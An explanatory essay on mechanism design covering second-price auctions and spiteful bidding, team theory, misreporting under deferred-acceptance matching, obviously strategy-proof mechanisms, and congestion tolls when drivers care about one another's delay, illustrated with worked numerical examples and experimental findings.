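# Self-Interest, Group Welfare or Something Else: What Mechanisms Should Assume About People

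## What standard mechanism design assumes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with choosing mechanisms, which are sets of rules that turn people's choices into outcomes. An auction turns bids into a sale and a price, a tax schedule turns earnings into payments, and a school-matching scheme turns ranked lists into school places. Game theorists mostly take the rules of a game as given and work out how people will play. Mechanism designers instead start from a desired outcome and look for rules under which people's own choices will produce it. Leonid Hurwicz started the field, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it, and the three shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

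*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) points out that people's preferences are private and that people disclose them strategically. This makes the designer's job harder. Suppose a seller wants a painting to go to the buyer who values it most. It is worth 10 to Ada and 7 to Ben, but the seller knows neither figure. If the seller fixes a price of 5 and sells to whoever names the higher value, both buyers will exaggerate without limit, because naming a higher value doesn't raise the price. If the winner has to pay his or her own bid, both will understate. Ada gains nothing by paying 10 for something worth 10 to her, so she bids less, and how much less depends on her guess about Ben. If she guesses badly and bids 6, Ben may win with 6.50 although she values the painting more.

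### The second-price auction

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a rule that removes the guessing. Each buyer hands in one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If Ada bids 10 and Ben bids 7, Ada gets the painting for 7 and is 3 better off, and Ben gets nothing and pays nothing.

Why should Ada bid exactly 10? Take any bid that Ben might make and call it *b*.

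- If *b* is below 10, a bid of 10 wins and leaves Ada with a gain of 10 − *b*. Any other bid above *b* wins at the same price, because Ben's bid sets the price and hers does not. Any bid below *b* loses and forgoes the gain.
- If *b* is above 10, a bid of 10 loses and costs Ada nothing. The only way to win is to bid above *b*, and then she pays more than 10 for something worth 10.
- If *b* is exactly 10, winning and losing both leave her with nothing.

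So a bid of 10 is at least as good for her as any other, whatever Ben does. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. By the same argument, bidding 7 is a dominant strategy for Ben. Neither buyer has to know the other's value or judge how clever the other is, which Vickrey called "a considerable saving in mental strain".

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if reporting truthfully serves each participant's assumed interests. The second-price auction has this property in its strongest form because truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others report. A weaker form requires only that truthful reporting be best on average when everyone else is truthful too. This weaker form relies on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

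### A loser who has feelings about the winner

Now suppose Ben knows that Ada values the painting at 10 and will bid 10, and that bids go up in steps of 0.10. Ben cannot win at a price he would like, but his bid still sets the price Ada pays. He can bid 9.90 if he resents her, or 0 if he is fond of her.

| Ben's bid | Ada pays | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (truthful) | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
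| 9.90 (spiteful) | 9.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 9.90 |
| 0 (fond) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The proof is correct, but it concerned Ben's own money, which is zero in every row. The weakness is that a dominant strategy only has to be at least as good as the alternatives, and many bids are equally good for a buyer who is going to lose anyway. Slight ill will or affection is then enough to decide between them. The bids 10 and 9.90 are even a Nash equilibrium for selfish buyers, since Ada cannot lower her price by bidding differently and Ben would have to pay 10 to win.

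Ben's trick costs him nothing only because he knows what Ada will bid. If she bid 9.50, his 9.90 would win him the painting at 2.50 more than it is worth to him. In *An Externality-Robust Auction*, Bartling and Netzer (2014) work out what happens without that knowledge. In their example, two bidders each value the object at either 1 or 2, and neither knows the other's value. Always bidding 2 halves a bidder's own expected gain and eliminates the rival's, while always bidding 1 halves the bidder's own and raises the rival's. If both values are equally likely, overbidding is worthwhile for a bidder who counts each unit of the rival's gain as a loss of more than half a unit, and underbidding is worthwhile for one who counts it as a benefit of more than half a unit. So uncertainty protects the auction only when bidders' feelings about each other's gains are mild.

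Economists use the term social preferences for preferences that depend on other people's payoffs or intentions. These include spite, altruism, dislike of inequality, and reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness and harm with harm. Ben might also behave like a friend without liking Ada. Bartling and Netzer mention firms that own shares in their competitors, which gives them a financial reason to let those competitors win cheaply.

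Experimenters have found for decades that people bid above their values in second-price auctions, but spite is only one candidate explanation. *Learning and the possibility of losing own money reduce overbidding* lists two others: people may enjoy winning, or they may mistakenly think that a higher bid buys a better chance at little cost. Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, ran an experiment that helps separate these explanations. Groups of four students bid three times with the same values, and learned more about each other each time. In the first auction, each knew only his or her own value. In the second, each also learned the value of one rival, so one bidder in every pair knew that the other would probably outbid him or her. Among these likely losers, the share of bids above true value rose from 13.8% to 31.6%, while among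 the likely winners it fell slightly. Mistakes should not depend on which bidder has the higher value. Joy of winning should produce bids above the rival's value, but about 90% of the likely losers' overbids did not exceed it, and many were just below it. In a questionnaire afterwards, 24 of the 40 participants said that they had overbid, and half of those volunteered that they had done it to cut the winner's earnings.

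*Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) removed the remaining risk by telling bidders the highest bid so far before asking for final bids. A losing bidder could then push up the winner's price with no chance of winning by accident. The most spiteful bid possible was one step below the highest, like Ben's 9.90. Nearly 70% of the bids by people who were not trying to win raised the price either as far as possible or not at all. An average level of spite would describe hardly any of the 45 students who had the opportunity to raise the price this way. Five did the maximum harm every time, and six never did any.

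I would be wrong to read these numbers as the amount of spite in ordinary auctions, where harming a rival is risky.

In Bartling and Netzer's experiment, bidders, who did not know each other's values, bid on average about 10% above their own value against another person and about 4% above it against a computer. A computer has no earnings for a bidder to reduce, so concern about the rival seems to explain a good part of the overbidding. The rest presumably comes from error or the pleasure of winning.

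### Behaviour and objective

A designer has to make a behavioural assumption about how participants choose, and set an objective for the mechanism. In Vickrey's auction, the behavioural assumption is that Ada and Ben care only about their own reward and do not make mistakes. The objective is to get the painting to the buyer who values it most. The two are easy to confuse, particularly because "group welfare" can be either something participants care about or something the designer is trying to maximise.

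The choice of objective doesn't determine the assumption about how people behave, or the reverse. In explaining the 2007 prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave social welfare and private profit as examples of a mechanism's possible goals. Suppose the seller of the painting now wants profit but still believes that both buyers are selfish. The change of objective alone gives the seller a reason to change the mechanism, by adding a minimum price of 9 to the second-price rule. Truthful bidding remains dominant, and Ada pays 9 instead of 7. But if the painting had been worth only 8 to her, nobody would have bought it.

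When the objective is welfare, the designer needs a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's payoffs into a single score. The most common one adds them up, sometimes with a weight for each person, as Maskin (2001) sets out in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*. Other formulas also reward equality, often measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same towards 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is the average absolute difference in payoff across all pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves, divided by twice the average payoff.

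A game that Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, describe makes the difference between these scores concrete. Four players put coins into a common fund, the fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a mechanism pays it back out. Give each player 10 coins and let the mechanism split the fund equally:

- If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 16 coins and the group has 64.
- If nobody contributes, each keeps 10 and the group has 40.
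- If one player holds back while three contribute, the fund grows to 48 and pays 12 to each. The three contributors have 12, the free rider has 22, and the group has 58.

Each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player, so a selfish player contributes nothing, and the only Nash equilibrium is for all four to keep their coins. This is a social dilemma because each player gains by not contributing, although all would gain if everyone contributed. A designer who compares total payoffs prefers the outcome with one free rider (58 coins, Gini coefficient about 0.13) to the one in which nobody contributes (40 coins, Gini coefficient 0). A designer who cared only about equality would prefer the outcome in which nobody contributes.

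If the mechanism instead divides the fund in proportion to contributions, each coin returns 1.6 coins to the player who gave it, so selfish players contribute everything. Tacchetti and colleagues report that under equal division real players soon learn to free ride and the fund tends to collapse, while under proportional division they quickly learn to contribute in full. The assumption of self-interest, which fails for Ben, therefore predicts behaviour fairly well in this game, at least once people have played a few rounds.

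### The three assumptions

Balaguer and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, complain that designers often make strong assumptions about how participants behave, what the designer knows beforehand, and what the goal should be. Their list is useful, but it is not a neutral survey of the field, because they wrote it to introduce their own method, HCMD-zero, which tries to avoid all three kinds of assumption.

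The assumption about behaviour covers both what people want and how well they pursue it, and either part can fail without the other. Ben's 9.90 follows correctly from what he wants, but the designer assumed he wanted something else. In Andreoni and colleagues' first auction, by contrast, 8.8% of bids were below true value overall but only 2.5% in the last ten rounds, which looks like people correcting a mistake. Practice and clearer instructions can correct mistakes, but they will not remove spite and might make it more effective.

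Some mechanisms require more prior knowledge than others. The seller in a Vickrey auction needs to know almost nothing, which is a large part of the auction's appeal. A seller who sets a minimum price needs a fair idea of what buyers are likely to pay. Setting taxes requires even more knowledge. Tacchetti and colleagues note that calculated optimal rates run from roughly 20% to 80%, depending on how strongly the economist assumes incomes respond to tax. Balaguer and colleagues also consider knowledge of a good existing mechanism to start from or to beat.

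They object that designers often choose the goal arbitrarily, without regard to what participants might prefer. "Arbitrarily" is a bit harsh, since there is a respectable case for maximising the total. A bigger total can be divided so that everyone has more, as when 64 coins are enough to give each player 16 but 40 are not. But this works only if somebody actually divides the total, and the participants may have views on how to divide it.

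Researchers who want to relax these assumptions often turn to machine learning, especially reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase that reward. In imitation learning, a program learns from records of what people did to predict what they would do next, without any theory of their goals.

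### Why designers assume selfishness anyway

Economists know that people are not always selfish, and they have reasons for the standard assumption that do not depend on its being true.

Assuming that people are self-interested keeps the mathematics manageable. In a single-item auction, the only thing the designer doesn't know about a selfish bidder is how much they value the item. If bidders may care about each other, the designer also doesn't know each bidder's attitude to every other bidder, which adds 380 unknowns when there are twenty bidders. The problem is already hard with selfish bidders. Tacchetti and colleagues describe even the auction with two bidders and two items as only partially solved.

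The revelation principle is a second aid to calculation. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory* explains that it lets theorists study only those mechanisms in which participants report their private information and do best by reporting it truthfully. Suppose that in some auction where winners pay their own bids, each buyer would bid half of his or her value. The auctioneer can instead ask buyers to report their values, then enter half of each report as a bid. Lying would gain a buyer nothing that bidding differently in the first auction would not have gained, so telling the truth is best. The second auction can therefore achieve whatever the first could. But the auctioneer has to know that buyers would have halved their values, and that knowledge comes from the behavioural assumption, so the simplification fails if the assumption is wrong.

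Assuming that people are selfish also lets designers prove guarantees. A proof applies to everyone who fits its premises, not only to the people who took part in an experiment. Vickrey's argument holds for any values and any number of bidders, so an auctioneer can rely on it without running trials.

Another reason to assume self-interest is that it protects against the worst case. This is the reasoning behind David Hume's maxim that in designing a government one should suppose every man a knave. A rule that works among selfish people does not depend on goodwill, and if people turn out to be nicer than assumed, that is a bonus.

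This last argument is weaker than it looks. Ben is worse than selfish when he bids 9.90, and the auction doesn't protect Ada from him. Nicer people are also not always better for the designer, since a seller who wants revenue gains when Ben is spiteful and loses when he is affectionate. Selfishness is the worst case only for some mechanisms and objectives, so the designer has to check whether it is the worst case for the ones at hand.

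### If everyone did aim at group welfare

The opposite of assuming selfishness is assuming that every participant wants exactly what the designer wants. Economists study this case as the theory of teams. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, picked the team as a particularly simple form of organisation to study first, and in 1972 he and Roy Radner published the standard treatment, *Economic Theory of Teams*. Nobody in a team has a reason to lie or shirk because, as Groves (1973) explains in *Incentives in Teams*, there is no conflict of interest and so no incentive problem.

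In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow (1982) gives a model in which several managers each hold one resource and know only their own stock. Making the product takes one unit of every resource, and any unit a manager does not send to production can go to a less valuable use.

One manager has bicycle frames and another has wheels. A truckload of each makes bicycles worth 1, while a truckload of either sold separately fetches 0.3. Each stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 truckloads. If the managers could see both stocks, each would send the smaller of the two amounts and sell the rest. But each sees only their own, so a manager with 9 truckloads of frames does not know how many would be matched with wheels if all 9 were sent, and any unmatched frames would be useless.

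Arrow proves that the best rule sets the same ceiling for every manager, and each manager sends everything they have up to that amount. With these numbers the ceiling is 4 truckloads. If the stocks are 9 and 2, the first manager sends 4 and wastes 2 of them. If both are 9, the team makes 4 truckloads of bicycles when it could have made 9. Although no manager is selfish, on average the rule captures only about 52% of the gain that full information would bring over selling everything separately.

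Part of this loss comes from missing information, and the managers could reduce it by talking, if talking takes little enough time and effort. They also have to agree on the rule in advance. Anything sent above the lower ceiling is sure to be wasted, so the right ceiling for one manager depends on the other's. Finding the best rules can be hard. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general team problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case.

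Public-spirited people also have to agree on what the public good is before they count as a team. If one player in the coin game wants the largest total and another wants equal shares, both care about the group, but each may still have a reason to mislead the other.

Groves was interested in getting selfish people to act like a team. In the version Maskin presents, participants report how much they value each possible decision, and the designer picks the decision with the highest reported total. Each participant then receives a payment equal to the total value everyone else reported for that decision, plus or minus an amount that the participant's own report cannot affect. Apart from that amount, a selfish participant's own value and the payment add up to the group's total. Selfish participants therefore do best for themselves by helping the designer find the best decision, which means reporting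 their values truthfully.

Vickrey's auction is a special case. When Ada wins, the others get no value from the painting, and her fixed amount is minus 7, the most they could have had without her, so she pays 7. Maskin also reports Green and Laffont's result that, under certain conditions on people's preferences, every rule that makes truth-telling dominant and always picks the decision with the highest total must pay people this way. Tying each person's reward to what the others report makes selfish people act as a team, and it also lets Ben raise Ada's price to 9.90.

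## Matching schemes in which people misreport although honesty pays

Ben bids falsely because he wants something the designer left out, but in centralised matching many people report falsely even though it seems this can only hurt their chances of getting what they want. A matching scheme assigns applicants to schools, degree programmes or medical residencies (training posts in hospitals) without prices. Applicants rank programmes, programmes rank applicants, and a computer applies a fixed rule to the lists. The US residency match and the school systems of Boston and New York use versions of applicant-proposing deferred acceptance, a rule that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962.

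### Deferred acceptance with three applicants

Cleo, Dan and Eva apply to three programmes, North, South and West, which have one place each. Cleo and Dan both rank North first, then South, then West. Eva ranks South first, then North, then West. North ranks Eva first, then Cleo, then Dan. South ranks Dan first, then Cleo, then Eva. West will take anyone.

1. Everyone applies to their first choice. North provisionally keeps Cleo and rejects Dan, and South keeps Eva.
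2. Dan applies to South, which prefers him and rejects Eva.
3. Eva applies to North, which prefers her and rejects Cleo.
4. Cleo applies to South, which prefers Dan and rejects her.
5. Cleo applies to West, which has a free place. Nobody has any applications left to make, so the provisional places become final.

Cleo started at her first choice and ended at her last, so she may think she aimed too high. Suppose she ranks South first instead. South keeps her and rejects Eva, Eva goes to North and displaces Dan, and Dan goes to South and displaces Cleo. North rejects her too, because it now has Eva, so she ends up at West again. No other list would do better, because whenever Cleo holds a place at North or South, she sets off a chain of rejections that pushes her out.

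The other applicants' lists and the programmes' rankings fix a menu of places that Cleo could get. We can find this menu by leaving Cleo out and having the programmes make offers to the other applicants, who each keep the best offer so far. The menu contains every programme that ranks Cleo above the applicant it ends up with, or that still has room for her. Here North ends up with Eva and South with Dan, so only West is on the menu. Deferred acceptance gives Cleo the programme on her menu that she ranks highest. Her list cannot change the menu, so a false list can't get her a better place and may get her a worse one. Economists call such a mechanism strategy-proof for applicants, meaning that truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for them, but this isn't guaranteed for programmes.

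Honesty can leave people worse off under immediate acceptance, which makes the places final in every round. If all three are truthful, Dan loses North to Cleo, can't get South because Eva already has it, and ends up at West. He could have had South by ranking it first. People respond to this difference. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of the field, nearly all school-choice experiments have found less truthful reporting under immediate acceptance than under deferred acceptance.

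Designers use deferred acceptance to produce a stable matching, in which no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to what they got. A stable matching may not make the applicants as happy as possible. Dan and Eva would both gain by swapping places, and Cleo would lose nothing. But with Dan at North, Cleo would have a legitimate complaint, because she prefers North to West and North prefers her to Dan.

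### Applicants who ranked a scholarship below no scholarship

Researchers seldom know what applicants want, so false rankings are hard to spot. *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, examines a market where some of them are obvious. Israel's graduate programmes in psychology adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Several programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarship was an honour and came with no conditions, and the organisers kept the rankings secret, so almost anyone willing to take the unfunded place should have ranked the funded one above it.

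In the 2014 and 2015 matches, 704 lists included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered a funded one. Of these, 137 (19.5%) put the funded place lower or left it out. The true share of false lists is probably higher, because other misreports, such as putting the wrong programme first, can't be detected from a list. It is hard to argue that these applicants didn't want scholarships, since 24 of the 289 lists that covered several such programmes ranked the funded place higher at one programme but not at another.

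The organisers told applicants in every email and letter to rank truthfully and warned that a false list could only hurt them. The website repeated this advice and showed a warning if someone ranked only one version of a place.

To estimate the cost, Hassidim and colleagues kept only the later list of anyone who had applied in both years, which left 130 misreporters. When they moved the funded places to just above the unfunded ones and ran the match again, 3 of the 130 gained a scholarship. When they moved the funded places to the very top, 10 did. Each of these people had lost at least about $2,050 a year. So between 2% and 8% of the misreporters lost a scholarship because of this kind of misreport.

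Misreporters lost more in Hungarian college admissions. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) cites an estimate that 12–19% of obvious misreports there were costly, at an average of $3,000–$3,500 each. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018), 23.3% of American medical students who had recently been through the real match submitted a false preference list in a simulated one, where doing so could cost them money.

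In Israel, applicants whom no programme had ranked were more than twice as likely to misreport as the others. This is awkward for one argument for deferred acceptance, that it protects people who are bad at strategising.

### What were they thinking?

Hassidim and colleagues suspect that most of these applicants misunderstood the rules. In ordinary life, you can lose an offer by asking for too much, and under the old Israeli system applicants could lose one by holding out for a favourite programme. If applicants are still cautious out of habit, misreporting should be more common among people who find the rules hard, and it should fall when the rules are easier to follow. In a survey after the 2014 match, 18% of respondents saw a strategic advantage in ranking programmes higher when their chances of admission were better, even though the question repeated the organisers' statement that there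 was none. Most of them could not explain what the advantage was. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, 2017) reviewed evidence from several countries and found that misreporting is more common among people with lower cognitive ability, as this explanation predicts. It is also more common among people who expect stronger competition, which fits several explanations.

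An applicant may also understand the organisers' promise and not believe it. If so, misreporting should depend on who runs the scheme and what applicants can check, and repeating the promise should do little to reduce it. Hassidim and colleagues quote a report on school choice in Denver and New Orleans, where many parents had heard the advice to rank honestly but few trusted it. In Israel, only three of the misreporters who answered the 2015 survey blamed misunderstanding or distrust. I doubt this number is reliable, because only 29 of the 53 misreporters in the survey admitted to misreporting, and people who have misunderstood a rule rarely know it.

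Some applicants may think that they have no chance of a scholarship and that it doesn't matter where they put it. For an applicant with no chance, many lists are equally good, just as many bids are equally good for Ben when he is sure to lose. If this is why people misreport, misreports should do applicants little harm and come mostly from weak applicants, and in Israel both are roughly true. But indifference explains leaving the scholarship out, which saves a little effort, better than it explains putting it in the wrong order, which saves none and occurred in 73 of the 137 false lists. Many of the misreporters also had a real chance, since departments were no less likely to list them as acceptable with funding.

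Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, argue that some misreporting is deliberate. In their theory, people compare what they get with what they expected, and feel a disappointment more strongly than a pleasant surprise of the same size.

Suppose an applicant is sure of the unfunded place and has a 5% chance of a $2,000 scholarship if she ranks it first. That chance is worth $100 on average, but ranking the scholarship first also raises hopes that may be disappointed. Models of this kind compare each possible result with each result she might have expected, and weight each pair by its probability. Missing the scholarship after expecting it has a weight of 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, as does getting it after expecting to miss it. If a good surprise is worth as much to her as the money involved,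 and a bad one counts 2.25 times as much, the net effect of the surprises is equivalent to losing 0.0475 × $2,000 × 1.25, or about $119. She is therefore about $19 better off not ranking the scholarship first. If her chance were 50%, the scholarship would be worth $1,000 on average and the surprises would be equivalent to losing $625, so she would rank it first. With these numbers, she does so whenever her chance is above 20%.

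This theory predicts that people will avoid small chances of good outcomes even when they fully understand the rules, so explaining the rules better would not change their lists. It also leaves unclear whether the designer should treat such a list as a mistake or as a real preference. Meisner (2021), in *Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness*, proposes a related motive, which is that people dislike being turned down by an option they have declared a favourite. In that model, even a very slight dislike can produce false lists.

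In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) ran a simple game with students. Four players see four money prizes, and each privately learns a priority score between 1 and 10 and submits a ranking of the prizes. The computer goes through the players from the highest score to the lowest and gives each one the prize they ranked highest among those still left. Ranking the prizes by value is a dominant strategy, but 29% of the submitted rankings did not follow that order. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the probability of misreporting rose by nearly 4 percentage points with each step down in score. Because the scores were set by chance, differences in ability can't explain this pattern, which shows that poor prospects cause misreporting.

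Hassidim and colleagues nevertheless thought disappointment was an implausible motive, because their survey answers did not support it and because, in their view, it could not explain the experimental results. Dreyfuss and colleagues later reanalysed data from this type of game and found that a model with loss aversion fitted better than one without it, which weakens the second objection. The most common error in Li's game was to put the second-best prize first and the best prize second. Someone might do this to avoid hoping for a prize they were unlikely to get, but it made up only 18% of the false lists. Disappointment probably explains some of the misreporting, but much of it is left for the other explanations.

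### Mechanisms in which honesty is obviously best

Li was interested in why some strategy-proof mechanisms are easier to understand than others. In the second-price auction, Ada values the painting at 10. To see that bidding 11 is pointless, she has to go through Ben's possible bids case by case. If she looks only at the possible outcomes of each bid, bidding 11 might win her the painting for 2, while bidding 10 might win her nothing.

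Now suppose the price rises from zero on a clock until one of the two quits. At a price of 6, Ada gets nothing if she quits, and she can do no worse by staying in until 10. Once the price passes 10, she can't gain anything by staying in, so she can decide when to quit without thinking about Ben.

Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where it differs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has such a strategy. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person who cannot reason case by case could recognise as dominant. Li also proves that the outcomes a designer can achieve with obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are exactly those achievable with promises that each participant can check from what he or she sees. In a sealed-bid auction,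 by contrast, Ada has to trust the seller not to invent a second-highest bid.

In Li's main experiment, 144 students played in 36 groups of four. Half of the groups played ten rounds of the sealed-bid second-price auction and half played ten rounds of the clock auction. If everyone plays the dominant strategy, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value in both formats. The table gives the average size of the gap between that bid and that value.

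| Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |

These are large errors, since a winner could expect a profit of only about $4 if everyone played correctly. The clock also did better in an unfamiliar version of the auction with a random surcharge, so familiarity with ascending auctions does not fully explain its advantage. But later experimenters who reused Li's materials traced almost all of the difference to the feedback bidders received, and found no significant effect of bidding step by step.

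Li also let some groups take turns picking prizes instead of submitting lists. With lists, 36% of games ended differently from how they would have ended under dominant play, compared with 7% when players took turns. In a single-round version with stakes twelve times as high, the figures were 40% and 8%. Spite is unlikely to be the reason, because the total prize money is fixed and the same gap appears in the auctions, where the total can change. Confusion about the lists could explain the gap, but so could fear of disappointment, because players who take turns pick from prizes that are actually available and don't have to hope for one they are unlikely to get.

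Deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version in general. Cleo might get South if she ranks it first, but end up at West if she ranks truthfully. Li cites a proof that for some patterns of school priorities, no sequence of questions removes this problem. Other patterns allow a step-by-step version that avoids it. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) uses one with four students and four schools, although its participants are AI language models.

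### Explaining the rules

Organisers who can't make it obvious that honesty pays have to explain why it does. The Israeli experience suggests that telling participants is not enough, and *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) concludes that they often have to see it for themselves. The report on Denver and New Orleans recommended simple tools that let parents run mock lotteries, which at least gives those who distrust the promise something to try.

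*Credibility in school choice* (2026) examines whether the authority could cheat by departing from the announced rules in ways no student could detect. It proves that when students may list only a limited number of schools, deferred acceptance is the only credible mechanism among those that are stable with respect to the shortened lists. But when lists are limited, honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be a student's best strategy. If Cleo may name only two programmes and honestly names North and South, she ends up with no place.

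There is also some doubt about how much the guarantee itself contributes to honesty. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) sets out to compare deferred acceptance with other mechanisms, including an efficiency-adjusted variant that would let Dan and Eva swap places if Cleo agreed to waive her complaint. An earlier experiment that the paper cites found more truth-telling under this variant than under ordinary deferred acceptance, even though honesty is not a dominant strategy in the variant.

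Giving people better information about their chances might help those who are too pessimistic. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, a research blog's account of a school-choice experiment, reports that participants lost places to people with lower priority less often when they knew the number of places as well as their own priority than when they knew only their priority. This still happened in some cases even where the dominant strategy was supposed to be obvious, apparently because participants used the information to strategise.

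## Road tolls when drivers care about one another's delay

Applicants in a matching scheme want the best place for themselves, even when they pursue it badly. Drivers who care about one another, however, may already want what the designer wants. If a city calculates a toll for selfish drivers but the drivers care about total delay, the toll can make traffic worse.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 for taxing people according to the harm they cause others. A thousand drivers travel between two towns each morning, by either a highway or a narrow shortcut. The highway always takes 1 hour. The shortcut takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so each extra car slows everyone on it by 3.6 seconds.

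The short cut is never slower than the highway, so selfish drivers all take it and all spend an hour. If only half of them took it, they would arrive in half an hour, the others would still need an hour, and the average would be 0.75 hours. If a fraction *x* of drivers take the short cut, the average is (1 − *x*) + *x*² hours, which equals 0.75 + (*x* − 0.5)². An even split therefore minimizes the average time, and the loss depends only on how far the split is from even.

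At the even split, each driver on the short cut delays the 500 people there by 3.6 seconds each, or half an hour altogether. Selfish drivers ignore this delay, so Pigou's remedy is to charge them for it. With a toll worth half an hour, the time and toll on the short cut add up to *x* + 0.5 hours, compared with 1 hour on the highway, so drivers stop switching when *x* is 0.5. No driver is better off than before, since those on the short cut save half an hour but pay a toll worth the same amount. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, and drivers benefit only if the city spends it on them.

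### The right toll for people who care

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, give each driver an altruism weight, here called *a*. A driver minimises his or her own delay plus *a* times the delay he or she adds for others. The weight is 0 for a selfish driver and 1 for one who cares about others' delay as much as his or her own. On the short cut this sum is *x* + *ax*. On the highway it is 1, because an extra car there slows nobody.

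Without a toll, drivers settle where (1 + *a*)*x* = 1, so fully altruistic drivers split evenly. The half-hour toll charges them for delay they cause others, which they already take into account. With it, they settle where 2*x* + 0.5 = 1, so only a quarter of them use the short cut and the average rises to 0.8125 hours.

With a toll of *t* hours, the share on the short cut is (1 − *t*)/(1 + *a*). Setting this equal to one half gives the right toll, *t* = (1 − *a*)/2. The designer can work out everything else from the roads but also has to know *a*.

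| Altruism weight | Right toll (hours) | Average delay, no toll | Average delay, half-hour toll | Average delay, 20-minute toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.778 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 0.778 |

Compared with the best split, wrongly assuming that drivers are selfish adds at most 0.0625 hours (just under 4 minutes) to the average trip, while wrongly assuming that they are altruistic can add 15 minutes. Hume's advice to treat everyone as a knave therefore does fairly well here. A designer who knows nothing about *a* can do better still with a toll equivalent to 20 minutes, which never adds more than 100 seconds to the average trip.

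The city couldn't set each driver's toll by asking how much they care about others' delay, because selfish drivers would claim to be fully altruistic and use the short cut without paying. There is also little evidence to go on, since Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of how altruism affects such systems. The formula also assumes that charging people doesn't change *a*, but the fines for late parents at day-care centres give reason to doubt this.

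Some drivers may also be more altruistic than others. *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic* (2019) covers the case in which a share *s* of the drivers are completely selfish and the rest want to minimise total delay. The selfish drivers all take the short cut, and the altruists join them only until half of all drivers are on it. The split is therefore ideal if *s* is at most one half. Above that, average delay is 4/3 × (1 − *s* + *s*²) times the best possible, so with 70% selfish drivers it is 0.79 hours.

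The half-hour toll, by contrast, produces the ideal split whenever at least half of the drivers are selfish. So if every driver is either completely altruistic or completely selfish, the city only has to know which group is bigger, but if everyone is somewhat altruistic, it has to know how altruistic they are.

### When one driver makes a difference

Economists and computer scientists measure the inefficiency of uncoordinated choices by the price of anarchy, which is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. For selfish drivers on Pigou's roads, it is 4/3 (1 hour against 0.75). This is also the maximum for any road network where each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and delays rise linearly with traffic. If all drivers have altruism weight *a*, Chen and colleagues prove that the maximum is 4/(3 + 2*a* − *a*²), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as *a*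 rises from 0 to 1.

The opposite happens when single drivers are large enough to affect delays noticeably, like a convoy of trucks on a small road or a big data transfer on a computer network. Chen and colleagues restate a bound that Caragiannis and colleagues proved for this case, (5 + 4*a*)/(2 + *a*), which rises from 2.5 for selfish drivers (*a* = 0) to 3 for fully altruistic ones (*a* = 1).

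An example adapted from Chen and colleagues shows how caring about one another's delay can trap drivers. Finn, Gita and Hugo can each take a short route, made up of their own bridge and lane, or a long route, made up of the other two drivers' bridges and one of their lanes (Gita's for Finn, Hugo's for Gita and Finn's for Hugo). Crossing a bridge takes 1.5 minutes per car on it, and driving along a lane takes 1 minute per car. Suppose all three habitually take the long route.

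| Who takes the short route | Finn | Gita | Hugo | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Finn | 6.5 | 7 | 8 | 21.5 |
| Finn and Gita | 5 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| Everyone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

A selfish Finn switches to save half a minute. Gita and then Hugo gain by following him, and they end up with the best arrangement. But Finn's switch delays Hugo by a full minute, because Hugo's long route runs over Finn's bridge and lane. If Finn weighs Hugo's time more than half as much as his own, he doesn't switch. If all three weigh one another's time this way, their trips continue to take 21 minutes when they could take 7.5.

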